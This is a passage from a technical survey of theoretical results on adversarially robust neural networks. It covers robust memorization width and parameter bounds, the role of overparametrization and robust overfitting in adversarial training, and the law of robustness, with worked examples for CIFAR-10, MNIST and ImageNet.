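The network's reported size depends heavily on how these weights are counted. Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues count only non-zero weights. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) counts every entry of every weight matrix, including zeros, which is the usual way to report a network's size. Counted this way, the same network has about 8.5 trillion parameters, and its size grows with N × d² instead of N × d.

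Li and colleagues also proved that robust memorization can require at least √(Nd) parameters, about 12,400 for CIFAR-10, compared with 224 for √N. Their proof again uses the VC dimension. Two balls with opposite labels can cover several chosen points, giving each its assigned label. A network that can robustly memorize any two centres can therefore label those points in any way, so robustly memorizing N points requires the capacity to fit more than N ordinary points.

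The number of points two balls can cover depends on ρ. For the ℓ2 norm, Kim and colleagues found that it is about 1/(1 − ρ²). This is five points at ρ = 0.9 but only one at ρ = 0.3, where the argument adds almost nothing to the ordinary √N. The argument gives the full √(Nd) only when ρ is at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10.

### Is the required width d or log N?

Yu and colleagues also proved that extra depth can't always make up for too little width. For some datasets with more than d points, no network narrower than d is a robust memorizer at every radius below δ/2, however deep it is. According to Kim and colleagues, this proof covers ratios of 0.8 and above.

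Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, seem to say the opposite. They write σ for the radius, so their σ/δ is ρ/2. In the ℓ2 norm, they prove that a network of width k can robustly memorize any N points with separation δ if

$$\rho \le \frac{N^{-2/(k-6)}}{6.6\,\sqrt{d}}$$

and that, for k below d, some dataset defeats every network of width k if

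$$\rho > 4832\, N^{-2/k}$$

The exponent comes from projecting the data into k dimensions. A random projection shrinks the gap between two given points by a large factor t with probability roughly t⁻ᵏ. There are about N² pairs, so the gap that shrinks most does so by a factor of about N^(2/k). For a fixed ρ, both conditions make the required width grow with the logarithm of N. If the width is fixed instead, ρ has to fall as N grows, so the compressed 12-unit-wide network of Vardi and colleagues can't stay robust at a constant radius.

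For CIFAR-10's N and d, the first condition shows that 28 units per layer are enough at ρ = 0.001. But it applies only for ρ up to 0.0027, about a hundredth of the measured 0.30. The second condition is even less useful here, because at ρ = 0.30 it rules out only widths of 1 and 2. These results are consistent with Yu and colleagues' because a logarithmic width is enough for very small ratios, while a width of d is sometimes necessary for large ones.

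### Why robustness sets a minimum width

Kim and colleagues connected the two results by proving that, for some datasets, the first layer must have at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units. (They write μ for the radius and ε for half the separation, so their ρ is the same as here.) The proof for d + 1 points needs only a little linear algebra.

One point is at the origin and has label 2. The other d points all have label 1 and are the unit vectors e₁ to e_d, each with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Each unit vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so δ = 1 and ε = ρ/2.

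Now suppose the first layer has m units. It multiplies the d-dimensional input x by an m × d matrix W, and later layers depend on x only through Wx. The network must therefore give x and x′ the same label if Wx = Wx′. These products are equal whenever x − x′ lies in the null space of W, the set of directions in which the input can move without changing Wx. The null space has at least d − m dimensions.

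An attacker can move eⱼ and the origin by up to ρ/2 each, so the difference between the two attacked points can be any vector within ρ of eⱼ. If the null space comes closer than ρ to eⱼ, the attacker can move the points so that the network gives both the same output, although they need different labels. So every eⱼ must be at least ρ away from the null space.

But they can't all be far away. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the directions perpendicular to the null space, of which there are at most m. The squared distance from eⱼ to the null space is the j-th diagonal entry of P. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the number of dimensions it projects onto, so

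$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \operatorname{dist}(e_j, \text{null space})^2 \le m$$

The average squared distance is at most m/d, so at least one unit vector lies within √(m/d) of the null space. Robustness therefore requires ρ ≤ √(m/d), or

$$m \ge \rho^2 d$$

With d = 3,072, that is about 276 units at ρ = 0.3 and about 2,488 at ρ = 0.9.

Without an attacker, one unit could fit this dataset by adding up all the coordinates, which gives 0 for the origin and 1 for every unit vector. An attacker can make this unit fail by changing every coordinate slightly, because 3,072 small changes add up. Giving each unit fewer coordinates to add limits the total change. At ρ = 0.3, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.15 can change the sum of 11 coordinates by at most 0.15 × √11, or 0.497, just under the 0.5 needed to confuse 0 with 1. With 11 coordinates per unit, 280 units cover all 3,072, so the bound of 276 is nearly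 exact for this dataset.

The same minimum applies in the ℓ∞ norm, because the unit vectors are still at a distance of 1 from the origin and the null space can only be closer. Kim and colleagues show that the first layer needs the full min(N − 1, d) units when ρ is above 1/2. This is because, in the same dataset, if m is less than d, the null space contains some direction v, which can be scaled so that its largest coordinate in absolute value, say the j-th, is 1. The point v/2 then differs from eⱼ by exactly 1/2 in that coordinate and by at most 1/2 in the others, so the null space comes within 1/2 of eⱼ. At SVHN's ratio of 0.67, some datasets of its dimension therefore need 3,072 units in the first layer.

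The main difference from ordinary memorization is that, with an attacker, depth can't make up for a first layer that is too narrow, because later layers can't recover the information it discards. In ordinary memorization, a network can be as narrow as a dozen units if it is deep enough.

### From no extra cost to a large one

For networks that succeed, Kim and colleagues also start by projecting the data to m dimensions. The projection shrinks the gaps between points, at worst to about 0.4 × √(m/d) of their original size, but leaves the radius of each ball unchanged. The balls stay apart as long as ρ is below that factor, so m has to be about 6 × ρ² × d, the same formula as in the lower bound except for the 6.

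The network's next step depends on the ratio ρ. If ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), the network lays a grid over the projected space, shifted so that every ball fits inside a single cell. It then rounds each input to its cell and memorizes the cells' labels with about √N parameters. The rounding removes the attacker's change, so robustness needs no extra parameters. But the balls must be tiny for all N of them to avoid the cell walls. For CIFAR-10's N and d, the limit on ρ is about 0.00000007.

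For ratios up to 1/(5√d), or 0.0036 for CIFAR-10, some balls cross the walls, so the network splits the points into groups and uses a differently shifted grid for each. The number of parameters rises from about √N to about N. The guarantee is also weaker. A random point in each ball gets the right label with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, but an attacker could look for the thin regions near the walls where the label is wrong. Kim and colleagues can remove these regions, but only by adding units whose output jumps from one value to another, which ReLU units can't do.

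Above 0.0036, the guarantee again covers the whole ball, and about N × d² × ρ⁴ parameters are enough. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the d weights needed to connect even one unit to the input.

| Result | Norm | Range of ρ | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | None | 0 | 12 enough | √N enough and necessary |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Below 1/2 | Nd enough | Nd enough (non-zero only) |
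| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | At least √(1 − 1/d) | No bound | √(Nd) necessary |
| Yu and colleagues | ℓ∞ | Below 1 | 3d + 1 enough; d necessary from 0.8 | Nd enough (non-zero only) |
| Egosi and colleagues | ℓ2 | Up to about 1/√d | log N enough | N enough |
| Kim and colleagues | ℓ2 | Up to 1/(5N√d) | log N enough | √N enough and necessary |
| Kim and colleagues | ℓ2 | Up to 1/(5√d) | log N enough | N × d^(1/4) × ρ^(1/2) enough, with a small error |
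| Kim and colleagues | ℓ2 | From 1/(5√d) to 1 | ρ²d enough, and necessary if N > d | Nd²ρ⁴ enough; ρ²d² necessary |

("Necessary" means that some dataset requires it.)

At ρ = 0.3, with CIFAR-10's N and d, the last row gives a lower bound of about 850,000 parameters, all in the first layer. The upper bound is about 3.8 billion, even ignoring its constants and logarithms, which is larger by a factor of N × ρ², or 4,500. Theory has almost completely settled the width, so the uncertainty is about depth. The known constructions process the training points roughly one at a time, so their depth grows with N, but nobody has proved that this is necessary. Kim and colleagues prove matching bounds for every ρ, apart from logarithms, when the data has at least about as many dimensions as points, but CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many points as dimensions.

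### How much of this applies to trained networks

The lower bounds apply to the worst possible dataset. In the proof, every unit vector differs from the origin in its own direction, so the first layer has to preserve thousands of directions. Photographs may be much easier to fit robustly. One could test this by finding the smallest number of dimensions to which CIFAR-10 can be projected while keeping images with different labels more than 2ε apart.

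The minimum width also can't explain why a wide residual network does better than a narrow one. It is a number of units, and a convolutional layer has a separate unit for every channel at every position. Even 16 channels at 32 × 32 positions make 16,384 units, more than five times the 3,072 input values, so the narrowest networks in this family already satisfy the bound at any ρ. The bound is much more relevant to fully connected networks, where a layer's width is its number of units.

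The upper bounds show only that suitable weights exist. Yu and colleagues can write down the weights of their very large network directly, but finding robust weights for a small one can be much harder. They prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with a single hidden layer of two units can robustly memorize a given dataset. The lower bounds also apply to trained networks, because if a network is too small to fit the data robustly, gradient descent can't find weights that do so.

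In practice, training does better than the constructions suggest. Li and colleagues point out that existing methods can reach nearly 100% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues also fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly, with far fewer than 100,001 layers. These results were tested with attacks, not proved, so they don't strictly establish robust memorization. But they suggest that CIFAR-10 is far from the worst case or that the constructions are wasteful, and probably both.

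Robust memorization also does not guarantee accuracy on new images, as the network of Yu and colleagues shows. On the 0–255 scale, δ − 2ε is 38 steps for CIFAR-10. If 38 of a new image's 3,072 values each differ from a training image's by one step more than the permitted change, that training image's Eᵢ falls to zero. For nearly every new photograph, all the Eᵢ would be negative and the output would be zero. The nearest label is 1, so the network would put almost every new image in the first class. Its accuracy would be about 10%, even though it is perfectly robust on its training set.

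A network that does well on new images has to get the right answer throughout the regions where each class can occur, and Li and colleagues prove that this can take exponentially more parameters than fitting the training set. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, studied networks with one hidden layer that minimize the ordinary training loss. They report that when robust memorization is much harder than ordinary memorization, these networks' robustness on new data has an upper limit, which may be low.

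## Network size and robustness on unseen data

Robustness on new images may require a more complicated function than clean accuracy or a robust fit to 50,000 training images does. But training may use extra capacity badly, so a larger network could also be less robust on new images. Theorists have constructed examples of both.

### A simple classifier that is accurate but not robust

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) distinguishes the complexity of a robust classifier from the data and computation needed to learn one. He assumes that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to recognize slightly altered images. He then constructs tasks where a very simple classifier is accurate but only a more complex one is robust.

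In one task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers. Given y, each number independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. One number predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of the sum predicts it very well. With d = 40,000, the sum averages 800 for one class and −800 for the other, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong for only about 3 inputs in 100,000.

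An attacker who can change every number by up to 1/2 can shift the sum by 20,000. That is 25 times the sum's average distance from zero, so the classifier fails on practically every input. Random changes of up to 1/2 would do almost no harm, because they mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 58.

Other linear classifiers have the same problem. On average, a linear score is on the correct side of zero by at most 0.02 times the sum of its absolute weights, while the attacker can lower it by 0.5 times that sum. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier gets at least a constant share of inputs wrong under attack, about 11% at this radius, but most do far worse. A classifier that uses a single number keeps its accuracy of 51%, since a change of 1/2 can't flip the sign of 1 or −1. A classifier that adds up three numbers withstands the attack only if all three are right,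 which happens 13% of the time. Linear classifiers therefore have to give up robustness to gain accuracy, even though the task itself doesn't require this tradeoff.

A robust classifier can round each number to +1 or −1 before adding them up. This completely undoes the attack, so the error stays at 3 in 100,000. A network can do the rounding with two ReLU units per number, because

$$\max(0,\,2x+1)-\max(0,\,2x-1)-1$$

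equals 1 whenever x is at least 1/2, and −1 whenever x is at most −1/2. The robust network then has 80,000 hidden units, while the merely accurate one has none.

That is still only two units per input. In another of Nakkiran's tasks, robust classification takes exponential time. The input contains d random bits and one extra number that reveals the label. The label is a function of the bits so irregular that any program computing it much better than chance takes time exponential in d. An ordinary classifier can just read the extra number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran concedes that such functions are unlikely to occur in nature, but a function that is merely too hard for networks of the size in use would have the same effect.

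Both examples concern representation, so better training can't make the simple classifiers robust.

### Exponential size for linearly separable classes

Li and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound on network size using data whose two classes are well separated and perfectly divided by a hyperplane, so the proof doesn't rely on building a hard function into the data.

In three dimensions, the construction starts with a square grid of points on a horizontal plane, with neighboring points at least δ apart. It raises each point very slightly if its label is +1 and lowers it very slightly if its label is −1. Points with different labels are still at least δ apart. The plane separates the two classes, and an efficient algorithm can learn a good linear classifier from a modest number of examples. But an attacker can push every point back onto the plane, where a classifier can only use a point's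 grid position to determine its label. A robust classifier therefore has to store the label for each grid position.

With d dimensions and m positions along each of the other axes, the grid has m^(d−1) points, where m is about 1/δ. The labels can follow any pattern. If networks with P parameters can be robust for every pattern, they can label all m^(d−1) points in every possible way, which is a statement about their VC dimension. The VC dimension of one architecture with P parameters is at most about P². The networks for different patterns may have different architectures, however, so Li and colleagues embed them all in one larger network with about P³ parameters, whose VC dimension is at most about P⁶. It follows that P⁶ must be at least about m^(d−1), or

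$$P \gtrsim \left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{(d-1)/6}$$

The bound holds for any robustness ratio ρ between 0 and 1, because the points can be as close to the plane as necessary. Even a network that may misclassify 10% of the points still needs a VC dimension of at least 0.05 × m^(d−1).

For CIFAR-10's dimension and separation, the grid has four positions per axis, and the bound comes to about 10^308 parameters, ignoring constants.

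### How closely photographs resemble the worst case

The labels in this grid can be completely random, in which case the labels of some points reveal nothing about the rest. Under attack, a network of any size could then only guess on grid points missing from its training set. Networks can do much better than guessing on photographs. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained with extra images reached a robust accuracy of 58.41%.

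The grid points also lie extremely close to the plane that separates them. If they were all farther than ε from it, the plane would be a robust classifier and the network would need no extra parameters. Linear separability therefore helps very little in this construction, because it does not guarantee a margin of any particular size.

Li and colleagues prove that if we know only that two classes are separated by δ, a network may need exponentially many parameters even to classify clean inputs. But networks of ordinary size classify clean photographs well, so photographs must have some helpful structure besides separation. That structure could also greatly reduce the number of parameters needed for robust classification.

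None of this contradicts the theorem, which only rules out a robust error below some constant. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still make far more errors than the 10% in the counting argument. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power causes these errors. This could be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it, since Gowal and colleagues made WRN-28-10 more robust just by adding training images.

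Li and colleagues also consider data on a manifold, a smooth surface with only k dimensions inside the d-dimensional input space. Images might lie near such a surface, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. In this case, the sufficient number of parameters is exponential in about k × log d instead of d. The lower bound is still exponential in k:

$$P \gtrsim \left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\right)^{k/2}$$

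For MNIST, Li and colleagues cite evidence that k is about 10. With that k and MNIST's separation of 0.737, the lower bound is below one parameter, while the upper bound at ε = 0.3 is around 10^170, again ignoring constants. The bounds therefore barely constrain how large an MNIST network has to be. The upper bound also assumes that the attacker stays on the manifold, so it doesn't cover PGD, which can change pixels in ways that don't occur in natural images.

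### When more parameters raise robust error

All these bounds concern the best network of a given size, which training may not find. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculate the robust error of a model that adversarial training actually produces. To make this possible, they study a very simple network:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{P}\theta_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

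Here σ is a ReLU shifted so that its average output is zero. The vectors wⱼ are fixed random directions, and training adjusts only the P weights θⱼ. This is called a random-features model.

The task is regression, which means predicting a number instead of a class. Each input x consists of d independent, normally distributed values with variance 1. The correct output is β · x plus random noise, where β is a fixed vector of length 1. The attacker can move x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, and training minimizes the worst-case squared error on N examples. (Hassani and Javanmard write N for the number of weights and n for the number of examples.)

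They let P, N and d grow to infinity with their ratios fixed. In this proportional limit, random differences between datasets average out, and the robust error converges to an exact value, which they find by solving an optimization problem with only five unknowns. In simulations with d = 100 and N = 300, the results of gradient descent closely matched their predictions.

The calculation becomes manageable because, in the limit, the largest error an attacker can cause at x has a simple form:

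$$|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$$

The error under attack is the clean error plus ε times the slope of f, and the slope is nearly the same at almost every example. This may explain why extra weights can hurt. A model with many weights can lower its clean error on the training examples by fitting their noise, which tends to make f steeper. New examples have different noise, so the clean error rises again, and the steeper slope lets an attacker add more error.

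With three examples per input dimension and almost no attack, the model shows double descent. As P grows, the error peaks at P = N and then falls again, reaching its lowest value when P is infinite. With stronger attacks of radius up to 0.5 and no noise in the data, the error is lowest at some finite P above N, and adding more weights beyond that point makes the model less robust. For radii of 1 or more, the error rises from the start, peaks somewhere above P = N, and then falls, but it stays above its starting value, so at every size the adversarially trained model does worse than always predicting zero.

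An ε of 1 is very large here, so this comparison is less bad than it sounds. An attacker who moves x that far along β shifts the correct signal β · x by a full standard deviation. Even with no noise and β known exactly, a linear predictor could only reduce the robust error from 1 to about 0.90, and at ε = 2 the best linear predictor is zero.

More examples don't necessarily prevent larger models from having higher error. At ε = 0.1 and with 100 or 1,000 examples per input dimension, Hassani and Javanmard find a setting where the error rises over the entire range of P/N, the number of weights per example. But a model with few weights per example isn't necessarily small. With 1,000 examples per dimension, a model with a tenth as many weights as examples still has 100 weights per dimension, which is plenty for learning a linear function.

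Hassani and Javanmard's task differs from those of Nakkiran and of Li and colleagues mainly in the function to be learned. In the earlier tasks the robust classifiers are too complicated for a small network to represent, whereas Hassani and Javanmard's target is linear, so extra weights add little. Hassani and Javanmard prove that overparametrization can harm a trained model, depending on the radius, the noise and the amount of data, but they don't show that this happens in deep networks, which also train their earlier layers.

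### More width and more training have different effects

Hassani and Javanmard analyze the exact minimum of the adversarial training loss, but for deep networks, getting close to that minimum can itself be harmful. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when they first lowered the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

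They found it on four image datasets and in both norms. The table gives the highest robust accuracy under PGD and the average over the last five epochs.

| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Best | Final | ℓ2 radius | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
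| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test images, which makes the "best" figures slightly too high. But with 10,000 test images, this could explain only a small part of an 8-point fall. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent robust overfitting and made the best result worse.

Ordinary regularization and data augmentation did no better than early stopping (keeping the weights from before robust accuracy starts to fall). Early stopping alone brought plain PGD training to 56.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the 56.6% Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% as training continued.

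Having more parameters than the data requires does not by itself explain robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues varied the width of adversarially trained networks and found the same double descent as in standard training, so robust error can fall again as networks become very wide. However, changing the width did not prevent robust overfitting. Widening a network and training it longer can both lower the training loss, but past a certain point longer training reduces robust accuracy, while greater width can still increase it.

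On CIFAR-10, the choice of epoch made a difference of 8.2 points, about four times what Mądry and colleagues or Gowal and colleagues gained from their larger networks. If only one of two networks of different sizes is stopped early, the difference between their results may come more from training time than from size.

### Generalization bounds as width and depth grow

Classical generalization bounds get worse as a network gets larger, so they can't explain why very wide networks do well on new data. In their 2025 paper on networks that minimize the ordinary training loss, Yu and colleagues prove a bound that improves with width. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of W₀ units can classify every possible input correctly, with an output at least c on the correct side of zero. Then any network of width W > W₀ that minimizes the training loss has, with high probability, a clean error of at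 most about

$$\frac{W_0}{c\,W}+\frac{d\,(W_0+c)}{c\,\sqrt{N}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller sampling term. More width lowers the first term without affecting the second, so it can't make the guarantee worse. It can't make up for a lack of data either. For some distributions, training can fail to generalize with fewer than about d × W₀ examples, whatever the width of the trained network. If a robust classifier really did need exponentially many units, learning it might therefore take an exponential amount of data as well.

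Yu and colleagues also give a reason to make a network larger than the minimum needed to represent an accurate classifier. For some distributions, a network of width W₀ can be 99% accurate, but every network of that width that minimizes the training loss is at most 60% accurate, however many training examples there are. The data contains a few outliers, and a small network can fit them only by getting many ordinary inputs wrong. A much wider network can fit both the outliers and the ordinary inputs.

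These guarantees are for clean accuracy. The upper limit that Yu and colleagues prove for robust accuracy barely changes with width, falling slightly as W grows. Widening a network trained only on clean data therefore can't raise its robust accuracy above this limit. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial training, which also fits attacked images.

Other researchers have bounded how much an attacker widens the gap between training and test performance. Some of these bounds contain the factor h√(K log K)/√N for a network with K layers of h units trained on N images. For four layers of 1,024 units and 1,000 images, this factor is about 76, but a difference in accuracy can't exceed 1.

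*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces this factor with ε times the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch a change in its input. Width and depth no longer appear explicitly, but they can still affect the product. If every layer can double a change, going from four layers to six raises the product from 16 to 64. The paper also bounds the gap between the average loss on the training data and on new data, but this bound shrinks only as N^(−1/d). For images the size of CIFAR-10's, d is 3,072, so halving the bound would take 2^3,072 times as many images.

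Chu also measured the gap between training and test accuracy in small convolutional networks, using 1,000 MNIST images and ten runs per setting. The baseline had four layers, including one with 1,024 units. Chu varied the width of that layer and compared networks with two, four and six layers. Chu reports that the gap did not grow sharply as width or depth increased.

This is fairly weak evidence about robustness. Chu trained against a single-step attack, which can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. Chu also does not state whether the accuracies are for clean or attacked images. The networks varied little in size compared with the two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, which differed a hundredfold in their number of weights.

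Even a well-measured gap can be misleading, because a network that fits its training data badly may have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, the narrow CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a much smaller gap than the wide one but was slightly less robust on test images.

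## The law of robustness: parameters needed for a smooth fit

The exponential lower bounds on network size rely on data that theorists constructed to be difficult. The law of robustness applies to ordinary random data, and it measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant instead of a perturbation radius. According to the law, a model with P parameters that fits N noisy labels of d-dimensional inputs has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(Nd/P). Fitting N labels normally takes about N parameters, so fitting them smoothly would take about d times as many. (The papers on the law write n and p for N and P.)

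### One neuron per data point

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured the law for networks with one hidden layer in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. Their inputs are random points on the unit sphere, and each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. They conjectured that, with high probability, any network with k hidden units that fits all N labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(N/k). For inputs of dimension d, each unit has about d weights, so the number of parameters P is about kd and the bound is about √(Nd/P).

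About N/d units are enough to fit the labels. For random data with CIFAR-10's N and d, that is only 16 units, but the conjectured Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d, or 55. To keep the constant from growing with d, the network needs about one unit per data point, which is 50,000. That many are certainly enough, because the following network fits the data:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} 10\,y_i \max(0,\ x_i\cdot x-0.9)$$

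The product xᵢ · x is close to 0 at every training input except the i-th, where it is 1. Only the i-th unit is active at that input, and it contributes 10 × 0.1 × yᵢ = yᵢ, the correct label. The slope on the sphere is at most 10.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when N is about equal to d, and for some polynomial activations. They also proved a version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound calculated from the weights. But as *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) points out, this doesn't settle the conjecture, because the upper bound can be large when the Lipschitz constant is small.

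### The general theorem and its premises

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a version of the law for almost any kind of model, including deep networks, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the true labels are 1 and −1 and a random 10% of them are wrong, σ² is 0.36. The best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ² on new data, so a model with a lower training error has fitted some of the noise.

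Suppose the average squared training error is at most σ² − γ for some positive γ. Then, with high probability,

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}}$$

leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors. The Lipschitz constant here is the global one, in the Euclidean norm. The theorem has these premises:

- The training examples are independent, and their labels contain noise (σ² > 0).
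- The model has P real parameters, none of them larger than some polynomial in N and d.
- The parametrization is smooth, which means that a small change in the parameters changes the outputs only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
- The dimension d is large compared with L²σ²/γ². (Without this premise, the bound loses only a factor of σ.)

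Isoperimetry means that a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every input. Formally, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with a probability of at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where c is a constant of the input distribution. For normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1, c is 1. With 3,072 dimensions and L = 1, fewer than one input in a million has a value more than 0.1 from the average, although two random inputs are typically 1.4 apart.

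Photographs of cats and trucks together might not satisfy this condition, but each class might satisfy it separately, and the premise allows such mixtures. A smooth function can have different average values on cats and trucks, but it cannot easily match a few wrong labels scattered among the cats.

### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

The proof divides each label yᵢ into g(xᵢ), the average label for that input, and the noise zᵢ. The training error of a model f is then

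$$\frac1N\sum_i z_i^2+\frac2N\sum_i z_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)+\frac1N\sum_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2$$

The first term is close to σ², the average of zᵢg(xᵢ) is close to zero, and the last term can't be negative. The error can therefore fall to σ² − γ only if the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) is at least about γ/2. In other words, the model's outputs have to correlate with the noise. (Bubeck and Sellke use γ/4, to allow for sampling error.)

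If a function is chosen before the data is drawn, isoperimetry implies that its values stay within about L/√d of their average. Multiplying these deviations by random noise and averaging over N examples typically gives about L/√(Nd). The probability that this average reaches γ/4 is at most about exp(−γ²Nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

Training chooses the function after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every function the model can represent. If there are M of them, the probability that at least one fits is at most

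$$M\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2Nd}{L^2}\right)$$

Real-valued weights give infinitely many functions, but if the parametrization is smooth, rounding every weight to a fine grid hardly changes the outputs. With q grid values for each of the P weights, there are M = q^P functions, so log M = P log q. A fit is therefore unlikely unless P log q is at least γ²Nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

The rate √(Nd/P) can't be improved in general. A model can place a smooth bump at each training input, with height equal to the label, and storing the inputs and labels takes N(d + 1) parameters. Random inputs are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap, so the Lipschitz constant stays bounded. With fewer parameters, the model can first project the inputs to P/N dimensions, which brings them closer together and raises the Lipschitz constant to about √(Nd/P). Without the projection, the model outputs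 zero for almost every new input, so it can fit the training data smoothly and still be useless for prediction.

### Putting CIFAR-10 into the formula

CIFAR-10's Nd of about 154 million falls between the sizes of WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16:

| Network | Parameters | √(Nd/P) |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter per image | 50,000 | 55 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 2.05 |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 1.52 |
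| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 1.10 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 0.76 |

It would be easy to conclude that WRN-46-14 is slightly too small for a smooth fit and WRN-70-16 is large enough. The constants in the theorem don't support this. For a family of M functions, Bubeck and Sellke's proof gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$\frac{\gamma}{100}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{c\,\log M}}$$

A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32P) networks, so log M is at most about 22P. With c = 1 and γ = 1, its largest possible value, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for WRN-28-10 is only 0.0044. But inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so any function that equals 1 at one of them and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. For exact fits to such labels, the proven bound is weaker than this simple one when a network has more than about 700 parameters.

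The constants are probably far from the best possible. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives an explicit factor of γ/512, before the logarithms, and describes the constants as unoptimized. The law is therefore more informative about how the bound changes with P than about how many parameters a smooth fit needs. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies P by 7.3 and lowers the bound by a factor of 2.7, whatever the constant.

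The right value of d is also uncertain, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than 3,072 independent numbers could. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 100, Nd would be 5 million, and WRN-28-10 has seven times that many parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke make estimates for MNIST and ImageNet, which they call highly speculative. For MNIST, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With 60,000 images, this gives an estimate of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is rough, but closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

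The jump may instead occur because small networks collapse to giving the same answer for every input. Kim and Wang mostly prevented this collapse by changing the training objective. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and the Euclidean norm.

For ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per image. A robust model would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks are too small.

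But Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. That makes Nd 560 million, within the range of those existing networks. They note that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension, so the lower estimate may be wrong. The prediction for ImageNet thus depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows to within a factor of fifty.

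### Noise, weights and depth

Without label noise, a small family of models could include a smooth function that is right everywhere, so no lower bound on P could hold for all data. Bubeck and Sellke believe some version of the law may hold without noise, but that proving it would require analyzing how training works.

The noise premise also suggests that stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the law's parameter requirement. Bubeck and Sellke regard the early stopping results of Rice and colleagues as confirmation. Those results are consistent with the idea but don't test it directly, because Rice and colleagues measured robust accuracy, not Lipschitz constants or the noise level.

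A limit on the weights is necessary because a single number with enough digits can store an entire dataset. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2 to the power 2^d. For up to 2^d/100 examples with random inputs and labels, some value of this parameter fits at least three quarters of the labels. The Lipschitz constant is only about d^1.5, whereas √(Nd/P) would be exponentially large. The activation function is too complicated for Bubeck and Sellke to write down, and they leave open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

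The limit on the weights may be unnecessary for networks with only one hidden layer. Peter reports that Shmalo proved the original conjecture up to one logarithmic factor, without restricting the weights, in a July 2026 preprint that covers all continuous piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU.

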